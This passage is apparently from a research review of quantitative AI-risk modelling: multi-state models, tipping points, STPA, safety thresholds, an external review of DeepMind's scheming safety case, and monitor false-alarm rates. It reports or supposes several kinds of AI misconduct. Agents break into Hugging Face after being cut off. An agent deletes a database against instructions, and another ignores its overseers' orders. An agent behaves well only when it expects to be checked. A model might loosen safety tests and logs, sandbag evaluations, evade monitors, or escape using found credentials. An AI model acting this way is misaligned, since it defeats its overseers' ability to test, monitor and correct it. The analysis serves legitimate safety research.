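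This took too long to repeat for the other eight models, so the team gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the profiles of five invented security experts and asked it for estimates. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The team could compare the two methods on the ransomware model, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

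In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, it fell. The simulated experts thought existing AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from the method. The experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which excluded the high values that had raised the baseline average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

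The numbers are also probably too low for the most extreme events, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage, not for the worst possible attack. SaferAI does not claim that its method suits diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market, so the method leaves out much of what worries Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues.

### Checking estimates against events

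The checks so far have tested how the estimates were made, not whether they were right. In one, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that an expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention and could recognise implausible figures, but the correct values were partly estimates too. In another check, the simulated experts gave similar answers when the team described an AI's ability with two different tests, but they could have been wrong both times.

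Murray and colleagues do not compare their estimates with later losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that there are too few data on harm clearly linked to AI, but that the recent absence of biological attacks puts an upper limit on their frequency. It proposes a future test for cyberattacks. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses do not change, that would be strong evidence against the model.

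The test would be harder to interpret than this suggests, because the models describe in detail how attackers might use AI but leave out how defenders would respond. Steady losses could mean that AI gave attackers little help, or that companies used AI to improve their defences just as quickly.

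## How are setbacks, recovery and feedback modelled?

OpenAI cut its AI agents off from the internet in early July 2026, but within days they were back online and breaking into Hugging Face. Fault trees and Bayesian networks cannot directly represent this kind of return to an earlier state. Multi-state models, system dynamics and agent-based models can, but they need numbers that are hard to obtain. Analysts can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which needs no probabilities, to find ways people could lose control of a system.

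### States and degrees

A multi-state model, or Markov chain, lists the states a system can be in. For each state, it gives the probability of moving to each of the others within one period, such as a month, and the probability of staying in the same state. These probabilities add up to 1. In an absorbing state, such as an unrecoverable catastrophe, the probability of staying is 1.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) lists ordinary operation, minor failure, major failure and repair as example states. If an AI system takes over part of a process, the modeller changes the probabilities the system affects and may add states for new kinds of failure.

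*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into degrees that could serve as states in a model. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate the economic damage.

| Degree | Meaning | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
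| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

The boundary between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion of damage. This is a 2011 US government threshold for an event of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Deviations already happen, as when an AI coding agent deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues think such events fall short of loss of control, though some may be early signs of it.

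One chart plots the scenarios by severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Both axes use the same estimate of economic damage, so the chart cannot show an event that is severe but easy to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates immediate severity from lasting effects. Humanity might recover from a terrible catastrophe, or permanently lose meaningful control of its future without one. In a multi-state model, persistence is represented by a low probability of leaving a state, and severity doesn't affect the calculation.

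Using the degrees as states in a multi-state model also adds an assumption about how one degree turns into another, because Stix and colleagues classified each scenario by its outcome. They thought an event could cascade from one degree to the next, but did not estimate how often this would happen.

### Recovery and repeated attempts

In this invented example, a contained incident corresponds to a Deviation, a severe incident to Bounded loss of control and a catastrophe to Strict loss of control. Ordinary operation and a permanently secured state, in which the danger has ended, fall outside these three degrees. Each row of the table starts from one state and shows which states the system may be in one period later.

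| Current state | Ordinary | Contained incident | Severe incident | Secured | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Contained incident | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe incident | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Permanently secured | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of eventually reaching catastrophe from ordinary operation, a contained incident and a severe incident. Each equals the average of the probabilities for the possible next states, weighted by how likely each move is:

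a = 0.85a + 0.10b

b = 0.60a + 0.30b + 0.10c

c = 0.30b + 0.60c + 0.10

The final 0.10 is the chance of moving straight from a severe incident to catastrophe. The secured state adds nothing to the first equation, because a system that reaches it can never reach catastrophe. The solution is a = 2/27, b = 1/9 and c = 1/3. A system that starts in ordinary operation eventually reaches catastrophe in 7.4 per cent of cases and the secured state in the other 92.6 per cent. The risk of catastrophe from a severe incident is 33 per cent.

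For larger models, the same calculation uses matrices:

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

B = NR

Q contains the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states, R contains the probabilities of moving from those states into absorbing ones, and I is the identity matrix. N gives the average number of periods the system spends in each non-absorbing state, and B gives the probability of each ending. In the example, a system that starts in ordinary operation spends an average of 18.5 periods there, 3.0 in contained incidents and 0.74 in severe ones. Each period in a severe incident carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.74 × 0.10, again 7.4 per cent.

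The result depends heavily on which moves people can reverse.

| Assumption about recovery | Eventual catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Any setback on the way to catastrophe ends the danger for good | 2.4% |
| The system can recover, but new incidents can follow | 7.4% |
| Contained incidents are reversible, but severe ones are not | 22% |
| Nothing is reversible | 67% |

Comparing the last row with the second shows how much recovery helps. Without it, every contained incident eventually becomes a catastrophe, so the only way to avoid one is to secure the system before the first incident. Recovery from contained incidents alone provides three-quarters of the reduction in risk, but the remaining risk is still three times as high as when people can also recover from severe incidents.

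A fixed-sequence model gives the 2.4 per cent in the first row by multiplying three probabilities. A system leaving ordinary operation has a 2/3 chance of moving to an incident rather than becoming secured. A system leaving a contained incident has a 1/7 chance of moving to a severe one, and a system leaving a severe incident has a 1/4 chance of moving to catastrophe. The result counts only systems that never return to an earlier state. The other 5.0 of the 7.4 percentage points come from systems that recovered at least once and later failed. Recovery lowers the immediate danger, but the system can still fail later.

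In this example, a policy that doubles the chance of recovery from a severe incident, from 0.30 to 0.60 per period, reduces the overall risk from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent. A policy that instead doubles the chance of permanently securing the system, from 0.05 to 0.10, reduces the risk slightly more, to 3.8 per cent.

If the system can never become permanently secured, catastrophe is certain in the long run, even with the same chances of recovery. Catastrophe takes 300 periods on average to occur, compared with 30 if nothing is reversible. If a period is a month, recovery increases the average time to catastrophe from two and a half years to 25 years, which could be very valuable if people use the time to find a permanent solution.

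Stix and colleagues make a similar argument without numbers. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause loss of control. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state, and think that most paths from it eventually lead to loss of control. Because no one can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, they recommend safeguards that would indefinitely keep this vulnerability from leading to loss of control.

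Their conclusion follows if the yearly chance of failure stays above some fixed level, however small, but not if the chance keeps falling. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves each year after that, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. It therefore matters whether safeguards can improve faster than AI systems become more dangerous.

The time horizon also matters. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe within the first ten periods is only 1.8 per cent, so ten periods without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about the eventual risk.

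### What a model without memory leaves out

A basic Markov chain is memoryless, so the next state depends only on the current one. In the worked example, a company that has just contained its fifth incident faces the same risk as a company that has never had one. In reality, the first company may have learned from its mistakes, or it may have grown careless because nothing terrible has happened.

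Suppose that after the first return to ordinary operation, the chance of another incident falls from 0.10 to 0.05 per period because the company has learned. The eventual risk of catastrophe then falls from 7.4 to 5.1 per cent. If the company instead becomes complacent and the chance of another incident rises to 0.20, the eventual risk rises to 11.5 per cent.

The basic model also treats the probabilities as constant, even though they may change as AI systems become more capable. It doesn't account for how long an incident has lasted, although a problem may be harder to fix after it has spread. And it groups together systems that may differ in ways the states don't capture.

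Modellers can deal with these problems by letting the probabilities change over time or by adding states, such as separate states for a first and a later incident. But going from five states to ten raises the number of possible moves between them from up to 20 to up to 90, and each move needs a probability. With few real incidents to learn from, most of the additional probabilities would be guesses.

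Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) had much more data for *SafetyDrift* because they studied small failures in a simulated workplace. They gave 40 tasks, such as summarising customer feedback or repairing a server, to an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet and recorded 357 attempts. After each step, they classified the agent's situation as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated, based on what data the agent had seen, which tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They treated violated as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave once it enters, because a file leak cannot be undone.

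The agents did not have to pass through the levels in order. From the mild level, they had a 13 per cent chance of moving straight to a violation at the next step. They were also more likely to commit a violation within five steps when starting from the mild level (46 per cent) than from the critical level (30 per cent). This was because the figures combined different kinds of task, and agents that reached the mild level were often doing research and communication tasks, in which every attempt ended in a violation. Within each kind of task, higher levels carried more risk.

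Dhodapkar and Pishori concluded that every unsupervised agent would eventually commit a violation. This follows from their model's design, in which an agent's exposure to sensitive data can never decrease and a violation is the only absorbing state. The model has no state for finishing the task safely, although 171 of the 357 attempts (48 per cent) ended without a violation. Agents debugging code committed violations in only 2 of 67 attempts. Failure is certain for the same reason in the worked example without a secured state.

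A statistical test also rejected the memoryless assumption. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly 75 per cent of the time, and adding the two previous levels raised this to 84 per cent. The assumption was still good enough for monitoring. A monitor based on the memoryless model caught 36 of 38 violations in new attempts and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe attempts, and a version that also used the previous level did no better. But the labels came mostly from fixed rules about tools and files, which could not detect whether an agent had removed private details from an email before sending it, so some of the violations may have been harmless.

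People may also not know which state an AI system is in. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be gradual, so nobody may notice when it happens. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) allows for this with a hidden state. Its model agent switches between behaving as intended and violating its instructions, and can switch back, but a catastrophe is a separate event with no return. If the agent starts violating its instructions at rate r and stops at rate s, the share of time it spends violating them before any catastrophe tends towards:

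r / (r + s)

If an AI system starts violating its instructions at a rate of 0.01 a day and stops at a rate of 0.09 a day, it will be violating them 10 per cent of the time. A single inspection would probably find it behaving well.

### Stocks, feedback and tipping points

System dynamics describes quantities instead of separate states. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away, such as the number of known faults that a company has yet to fix. Flows add to the stock or reduce it:

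change in stock = inflow − outflow

Feedback arises when the size of the stock affects the flows into or out of it. Suppose a company discovers 50 new faults in its AI systems each week and can fix 60, but if the backlog exceeds 200, emergencies take up so much of the engineers' time that they can fix only 40. A backlog of 190 falls by 10 a week until it is gone, while a backlog of 210 rises by 10 a week. A backlog of 200 is therefore a tipping point, a level beyond which the system moves towards a different outcome.

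*Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) lists three ways in which a system can tip, and each could happen to this company:

- **Noise-induced tipping:** a random shock pushes the system over the edge. A bad week with 30 extra faults would raise the backlog from 190 to 210.
- **Bifurcation:** conditions change until the safe outcome no longer exists. If the company keeps discovering more than 60 new faults a week, the backlog will grow whatever its starting level.
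- **Rate-dependent tipping:** conditions change too quickly for the system to adjust. If the number of new faults rises to 70 a week over two years, the company may have time to hire more engineers. If it rises overnight when the backlog is 150, the backlog will reach 200 in five weeks, perhaps before anyone new has started work.

These distinctions affect which safeguard would help. Spare capacity protects against random shocks but only delays a bifurcation. Slowing the introduction of new systems helps most when the danger comes from the speed of change.

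Feedback can develop far faster than people can respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs entered an unexpected feedback loop. The paper suggests that fast-moving AI agents could make such instability more common.

Researchers have used similar mathematics to study how people become terrorists. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) reviews many of these models. In a compartment model, each stock is a group of people, and recruitment and de-radicalisation are the flows between groups. One of the first such models divided a population into people with no interest in a radical ideology, people open to it, recent converts and committed fanatics. In this model, people become more radical through contact with those further along, and they can return directly to the uninterested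 group from any stage.

This model has a threshold. Radicalism eventually dies out if people who are open to the ideology lose interest faster than the movement attracts new ones. Even then, a small group of fanatics can grow large before it disappears. A system that will return to safety in the long run may therefore still be dangerous in the meantime.

A simpler model shows where such a threshold comes from. It divides society into a mainstream whose views never change and a minority whose members are either peaceful or opposed to the mainstream. If C, P and O are the shares of the population in the mainstream, the peaceful minority and the opposition, then:

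rate of change of O = βOP − αCO

β is how effectively opponents recruit peaceful members of the minority, and α is how effectively the mainstream wins opponents back. The opposition dies out if the mainstream's share of the population, C, is greater than β / (α + β). If both sides are equally persuasive, this threshold is 50 per cent. In that case, the opposition settles at 20 per cent of the population when the mainstream is 40 per cent, but disappears when the mainstream is 55 per cent. With either mainstream size, individuals can move between the peaceful minority and the opposition many times.

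A society can recover from radicalisation even if no radical ever changes back. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a model that includes people's ages and divides them into non-radicals, activists and radicals. If activists become radicals quickly and permanently, few activists are left to recruit others. The movement then fades as its members grow old, and the next generation starts again. The model produced cycles of about 40 years, which matches a theory that terrorism comes in generational waves. This match is weak evidence for the model, because the cycle length depends partly on the ages at which the modellers assumed people could join and leave.

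The distinction between individuals and society also applies to AI. A developer might be unable to correct a misaligned model but still return to a safer state by withdrawing it. If the next model had the same fault, the cycle would repeat.

Many of these models are reversible but still fix the order of stages. In the model with four groups, people can leave at any point but cannot skip a stage on the way up. Chuang and D'Orsogna note that most of the models they had reviewed up to that point assume a linear path in which violence requires extreme beliefs. Allowing recovery therefore answers only one of the criticisms of stage models.

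Researchers have tested a few models against data. In one study, they tracked 196 groups of Islamic State supporters on VKontakte, a Russian social network, over eight months in 2015. They modelled how groups merged and broke up, and predicted that the number of large groups of size s would be proportional to s^−2.5. The observed exponent was −2.33. The model also suggested that if the authorities shut groups down too slowly, many would merge into one very large group. The match in group sizes is useful evidence for the model, but other mechanisms can produce similar patterns.

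### Simulating individuals

Compartment models treat everyone in a group as identical and equally likely to meet. An agent-based model instead represents each person, company or AI system separately and gives it rules for responding to others. The modeller runs the simulation many times, usually with some random variation, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a model in which people on a square grid compare their opinions with those of their neighbours. Large differences create tension, and people with little tolerance for disagreement respond by becoming radical. At high tolerance, a single radical in the middle of the grid converts nobody. At medium tolerance, radicalism spreads from that person until it covers the grid. At low tolerance, clusters of radicals appear even among people who have never met a radical. A rule that attributes each person's radicalisation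 to an earlier recruiter could not explain these clusters.

Who influences whom can also determine whether recovery lasts. In another simulation, researchers started with four connected fanatics, who could spontaneously return to the general population, and added new people one at a time. In one version, longer-standing members influenced newcomers but not the reverse. Moderate extremism sometimes spread widely, but everyone eventually returned to ordinary views. In the other version, influence ran in both directions. For some rates of de-radicalisation, similar numbers of people remained at each of the four levels of extremism because they kept reinforcing one another's views.

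The same question arises for groups of AI agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared a message board, so they could influence one another. If the result for people also held for AI agents, removing a few agents would help less than cutting off their communication. But AI agents do not form opinions the way people do, so researchers would have to test this.

Agent-based models can include almost any behaviour, which makes them hard to check. A modeller who adjusts many rules can often reproduce a known pattern without capturing its causes. The model may then fail when circumstances change, which is when people most need it.

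### Finding weak points in control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if nobody is controlling how the parts interact. STPA comes from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, and safety specialists have used it in other industries for years.

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how STPA could be used for AI. It follows the method's four steps, and its main example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and report planned bombings.

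**Analysts define the losses and hazards.** A loss is a harm that people want to prevent, here a bomb exploding in a crowded place. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, here an unidentified bomb threat.

The analyst draws the control structure, in which a controller sends commands to the process it controls and receives information back. In the example, human overseers can update the AI agent or take it out of use. They learn how well it works by checking samples of the messages it did and did not report, and by comparing its reports with other intelligence.

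**Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts consider four ways in which a command, or the lack of one, could be dangerous.

| Type of unsafe action | Example with the AI agent |
|---|---|
| People don't act when they need to | The overseers leave a faulty agent in use |
| People act when they don't need to | They update an agent that works, and the update causes new errors |
| People act at the wrong time | They withdraw a faulty agent too late |
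| An action lasts for the wrong length of time | They wrongly conclude that a withdrawn agent is safe and bring it back too soon |

The last of these is a failed recovery. A multi-state model would show it as a return to ordinary operation followed by another incident, while an analyst using STPA would investigate why the overseers thought the agent was safe.

The unsafe actions could come about if the overseers misunderstand the agent, receive misleading information or depend on it too much to switch it off. For example, the agent might work out which messages they will check and behave well only in those, so they would have no reason to correct it.

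In another scenario, the agent is right and the overseers are wrong. They tell it to report every message containing a certain word. It predicts that this would produce too many false alarms for the staff to handle, so it ignores the instruction. The overseers notice and force it to obey, which makes them more likely to miss a bomb threat. Both sides are trying to prevent an attack, so a model that started with a misaligned AI would have left this scenario out.

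The method also does not assume that events happen in a set order. Barrett and colleagues recommend working backwards from the hazard to its causes, partly because a cause and its hazard can arise at the same time. The lack of a working off-switch, for instance, may be dangerous as soon as a system is in use.

The team used this kind of reasoning to produce a general table of causes that other analysts can use as prompts. Some causes lie in the AI system, such as deception or unexpected abilities, and others lie in the people and institutions around it. For example, an organisation may relax its safety rules after a period without accidents, mistaking good luck for proof that it never needed them. Leveson observed that controls often weaken in this way long before an accident. To reflect this, a multi-state model would need the chance of an incident to rise during ordinary operation instead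 of staying constant.

Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to apply to the intelligence agency, and many of its entries fitted. This is only a modest test, because they wrote the table and invented the case. They did not compare their approach with other methods or measure how many dangers it missed, and they do not claim that it finds every route to loss of control. They cite another 2025 study, by Simon Mylius, which found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

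The detailed analysis also covers only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a system containing AI while it is in use. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, AI systems that improve themselves and situations in which nobody is in overall control, so it largely excludes gradual disempowerment and the attack on Hugging Face. Whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people is an open question. If no effective control is possible, the analysis might at least show designers that they should not build the system.

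### Choosing a method

An analyst can combine these methods, for instance by using STPA to find ways a recovery might fail, simulating AI agents to study how a failure would spread, and then estimating the probabilities for a multi-state model. Moving from a description to a probability always requires further evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for example, scores different pathways but cautions that converting the scores into a probability of catastrophe would require a separate model and data to support it.

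Recovery and feedback are worth modelling when they could change a decision, such as whether to repair a system quickly or secure it permanently. Some questions need only a simpler method. For example, a company can use a fault tree to check whether two safeguards share a power supply, and simulating the whole company would only add assumptions.

| Method | What it can represent | Data it needs | Main weakness |
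|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sequence model | One route through required stages | The probability of each stage if the earlier ones have happened | Leaves out other routes and repeated attempts |
| Fault tree or event tree | Combinations of failures, or different outcomes of one event | Probabilities of failures and branches | Cannot directly show recovery or feedback |
| Bayesian network | Common causes, and how new evidence changes an estimate | A probability for each combination of direct causes | Cannot contain loops, and needs many estimates if events have many causes |
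| Multi-state model | Setbacks, recovery, repeated attempts and permanent endings | How often systems move between states, including moves back to safety | Ignores history unless the modeller adds more states |
| System dynamics | Gradual build-up, delays, feedback and tipping points | Starting amounts, rates of change and the strength of each feedback | Hides differences between individuals, and small errors near a tipping point can reverse the result |
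| Agent-based model | Differences between individuals, and who influences whom | Rules of behaviour and a map of contacts | Different rules can produce the same pattern, so a good match may be misleading |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis | Failures of control, including accidents in which every part works as intended | Detailed knowledge of who controls what and what information they receive | Does not show how likely each danger is |

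## What follows for warning signs and safety thresholds?

AI companies use pathway models mostly to choose safety thresholds. A safety threshold is a level, usually of some ability, at which a company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold gives useful warning only if a model reaches it before the harm occurs, so a company that relies on thresholds is assuming that events will happen in that order.

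### How companies set thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It lists capability thresholds first among the common elements.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026, the latest on its *Frontier safety* page) explicitly links safety thresholds to pathway models. DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model has reached one, DeepMind must judge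 the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it, partly on the basis of a safety case.

Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that may arise earlier. One covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can learn enough about its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

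The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI also combines pathways with capabilities. Chin, writing in September 2025, quotes its definition of risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The definition doesn't require a single route or a fixed order. But the code's risk tiers depend on capabilities, so a company could map a branching pathway and still base its decision on one test score. The four risks Chin lists from the code (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) closely match DeepMind's.

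### Where a capability has to come first

The assumption that capability comes before harm is clearest in Google DeepMind's rule for accepting risk. If a model has reached none of the capability levels, DeepMind deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning is sound for some dangers. For example, a model that knows little biology cannot give expert help with a biological weapon, in whatever order the attacker works. But a model can also do harm because it is bad at something, and a capability threshold will not detect that.

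A second assumption is that harm can't happen during development. DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards for public release and for high-risk use inside the company, but not for further development. The attack on Hugging Face came before any release, so safeguards added at release would have been too late.

DeepMind also assesses models at various points during development, and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). But a rule that accepts any model below every threshold still relies on the company having found all the important paths to catastrophe.

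### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, DeepMind published a safety case that put this kind of reasoning in a form outsiders could check. It concerned scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

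In a fault tree, the two abilities would sit below an AND gate, so showing that one is missing is enough. This appeals to developers because they do not have to prove that the model's goals are good.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, using a review method that Bloomfield had helped to develop. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning clearly and publishing its tests, but found gaps in both premises.

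DeepMind had based the need for stealth on how companies supervise people. If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, a misaligned AI under similar supervision would need similar skill. The reviewers found no data or worked examples behind this, and offered two counter-examples in which large losses occurred without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

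Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike case meets their definition. Both events were accidents. They show that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks, but a saboteur could not count on that happening. Still, the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm.

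The premise about Gemini's abilities rested on 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Nine of the 11 tested whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a monitor, meaningfully supported the claim. In another test, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

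The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly at the skills tested, but only weak evidence that it would lack them once deployed. A deployed model may have tools, a memory and instructions that supply knowledge it failed to find in a test. Gemini might also have done badly on the tests on purpose, a possibility DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out.

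### Routes around the two abilities

The reviewers also drew up their own pathways to severe harm and asked which abilities each one needed.

| Pathway | How the harm comes about | Is situational awareness needed? | Is stealth needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards | It makes small changes to tests, monitors or logs, and a more capable successor exploits them | Probably | Generally not |
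| People rely too much on AI | Staff hand over more and more work until they no longer understand it well enough to spot a fault | No | No |
| A misaligned model acts directly | It combines many steps that each look harmless, then disables safeguards or copies itself elsewhere | Yes, but less than DeepMind assumed | Yes, but less than DeepMind assumed |
| An employee makes a mistake | Someone gives a model too much access or approves a faulty change | No, though it would help | No, though it would help |

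In the first pathway, a model that helps write DeepMind's safety tests might slightly loosen how one of them is scored. Staff could miss the change because AI systems produce so much code. Months later, the company would test a stronger model against the weaker standard and find nothing wrong. The warning system itself would have failed, and testing each model separately would not reveal the connection. The reviewers rated this pathway's plausibility as low to moderate, but thought it was becoming more likely.

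Ordinary unreliability is enough in some of the other cases. In one scenario, a coding assistant changes the settings of a live system and an engineer approves the change. A normal rise in traffic then sets off cascading failures at Google Cloud that affect payment companies, airlines and hospitals. In another, a researcher tests an agent using a powerful account with open internet access, and the agent finds credentials and escapes. The attack on Hugging Face, three months after the review appeared, makes this scenario harder to dismiss, although it is only a partial match because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline.

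How much this damages the safety case depends on what DeepMind meant to claim. The safety case's main claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but most of its text is about scheming. If the claim is only about scheming, it does not cover over-reliance and employee error, and DeepMind could answer that other safeguards deal with them. The two pathways with a misaligned model would still be relevant, and they cast more doubt on the need for exceptional stealth than on the need for situational awareness. The reviewers' ratings are also judgements. The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one.

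The reviewers let DeepMind comment on a draft but printed no reply, and DeepMind does not appear to have published one. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, released ten days before the review, partly addresses the objection about stealth. The new tracked level requires a model to get round only "basic oversight mechanisms", which is much easier than matching the most skilled humans, but the level still requires both abilities.

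By October 2026 it had become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes DeepMind as saying it cannot rule out that its newest model approaches the tracked level without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore goes beyond thresholds and also assesses the model's alignment and, more broadly, the risk of loss of control.

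### What a missing precursor shows

The dispute illustrates the general rule that the absence of a precursor is reassuring only if every route to the harm passes through it. In a fault tree, this means the precursor must appear in every minimal cut set. If some routes avoid the precursor, its absence rules out only the routes that include it.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 10 per cent chance of severe harm if it does. Suppose also that tests never detect the ability in a model that lacks it. The table compares a case where every route to severe harm requires the ability with a case where other routes carry a 4 per cent risk even without it.

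| | Risk before testing | Risk after a perfect test finds nothing | Risk after a test that misses the ability one time in five finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route needs the ability | 5% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Some routes do not | 7% | 4% | 5% |

In the second world, perfecting the test lowers the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, and more testing for the same ability cannot lower it further. The developer would do better to look for the other routes.

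A test result showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability also goes out of date. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors within four months. As the reviewers point out, situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities that its safety case depended on the model lacking.

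Finding a precursor proves little by itself either, just as few people with radical ideas ever act on them.

### Why most alarms are false

Companies also monitor individual runs, in which an AI system works through one task. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million runs would then produce these results:

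| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent. If b is the share of runs that are harmful, s the share of these that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

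Catching every harmful run would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 harmless runs.

A monitor can therefore do well in an experiment and badly in use. Most of the alarms in Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulated workplace flagged real violations, but so many of the attempts were violations that few could trigger a false alarm. If only 1 in 10,000 attempts were a violation, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

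Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,089 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year for one person, so staff would probably start to skim. The reviewers list this alert fatigue among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight, along with time pressure and too much trust in automated systems.

Even so, an alarm raises the chance that a run is harmful about 89-fold, from 0.01 to 0.9 per cent. That justifies a minor, reversible response, such as pausing the run, but not withdrawing the whole model. A second monitor with the same accuracy could then check the flagged runs, though it would add nothing if it made the same mistakes as the first. If its errors were independent, about 45 per cent of the runs flagged by both would be harmful, but the two monitors together would miss 19 harmful runs instead of 10.

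The total number of alarms can be more informative than any single alarm. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 runs a day and normally gets about 100 false alarms. If 700 agents joined an attack, as at Hugging Face, the monitor would raise about 720 alarms. Because copies of a model can fail together, they can cause a sudden rise in alarms, which is easier to spot than a single bad run.

### Three policies compared

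Suppose a developer or government can do only one of three things: block one route, reduce a common cause or improve recovery. All three lowered the risk in the earlier invented examples, but the figures for recovery came from a different model, so the examples don't show how the three policies rank. It is better to compare how well each policy would reduce the risk from a route that nobody had listed.

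| Policy | Example | When it works best | Effect on an unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one route | Stop thieves from copying a model | The route carries much of the risk and attackers cannot easily switch | None |
| Reduce a common cause | Limit how far AI speeds up AI research | The cause really does lie behind several routes | Helps if the route shares the cause |
| Improve recovery | Practise stopping every copy of an agent | People notice the problem in time and can still undo it | Helps if people notice in time |

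Policies that block a route are the easiest to check. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft as models become more dangerous, including background checks and round-the-clock response teams. It also warns that some safeguards do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. For example, thieves who cannot steal one company's model may be able to steal a rival's.

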